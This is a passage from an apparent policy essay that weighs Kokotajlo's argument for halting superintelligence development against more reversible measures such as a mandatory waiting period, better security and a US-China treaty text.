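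Kokotajlo's side can fairly reply that superintelligence would be the least reversible step, so a halt keeps more options open than it closes. That is a strong argument if the danger is a year away. But the forecast behind it moved by more than a year this autumn, largely because of one company's data, and the effect of a halt by the United States alone would depend on China's response. A mandatory waiting period, better security and a treaty text that both governments have discussed would all be easier to correct than a halt if the assumptions about timing or China proved wrong. They would also make a halt quicker to arrange if the evidence for one became stronger.
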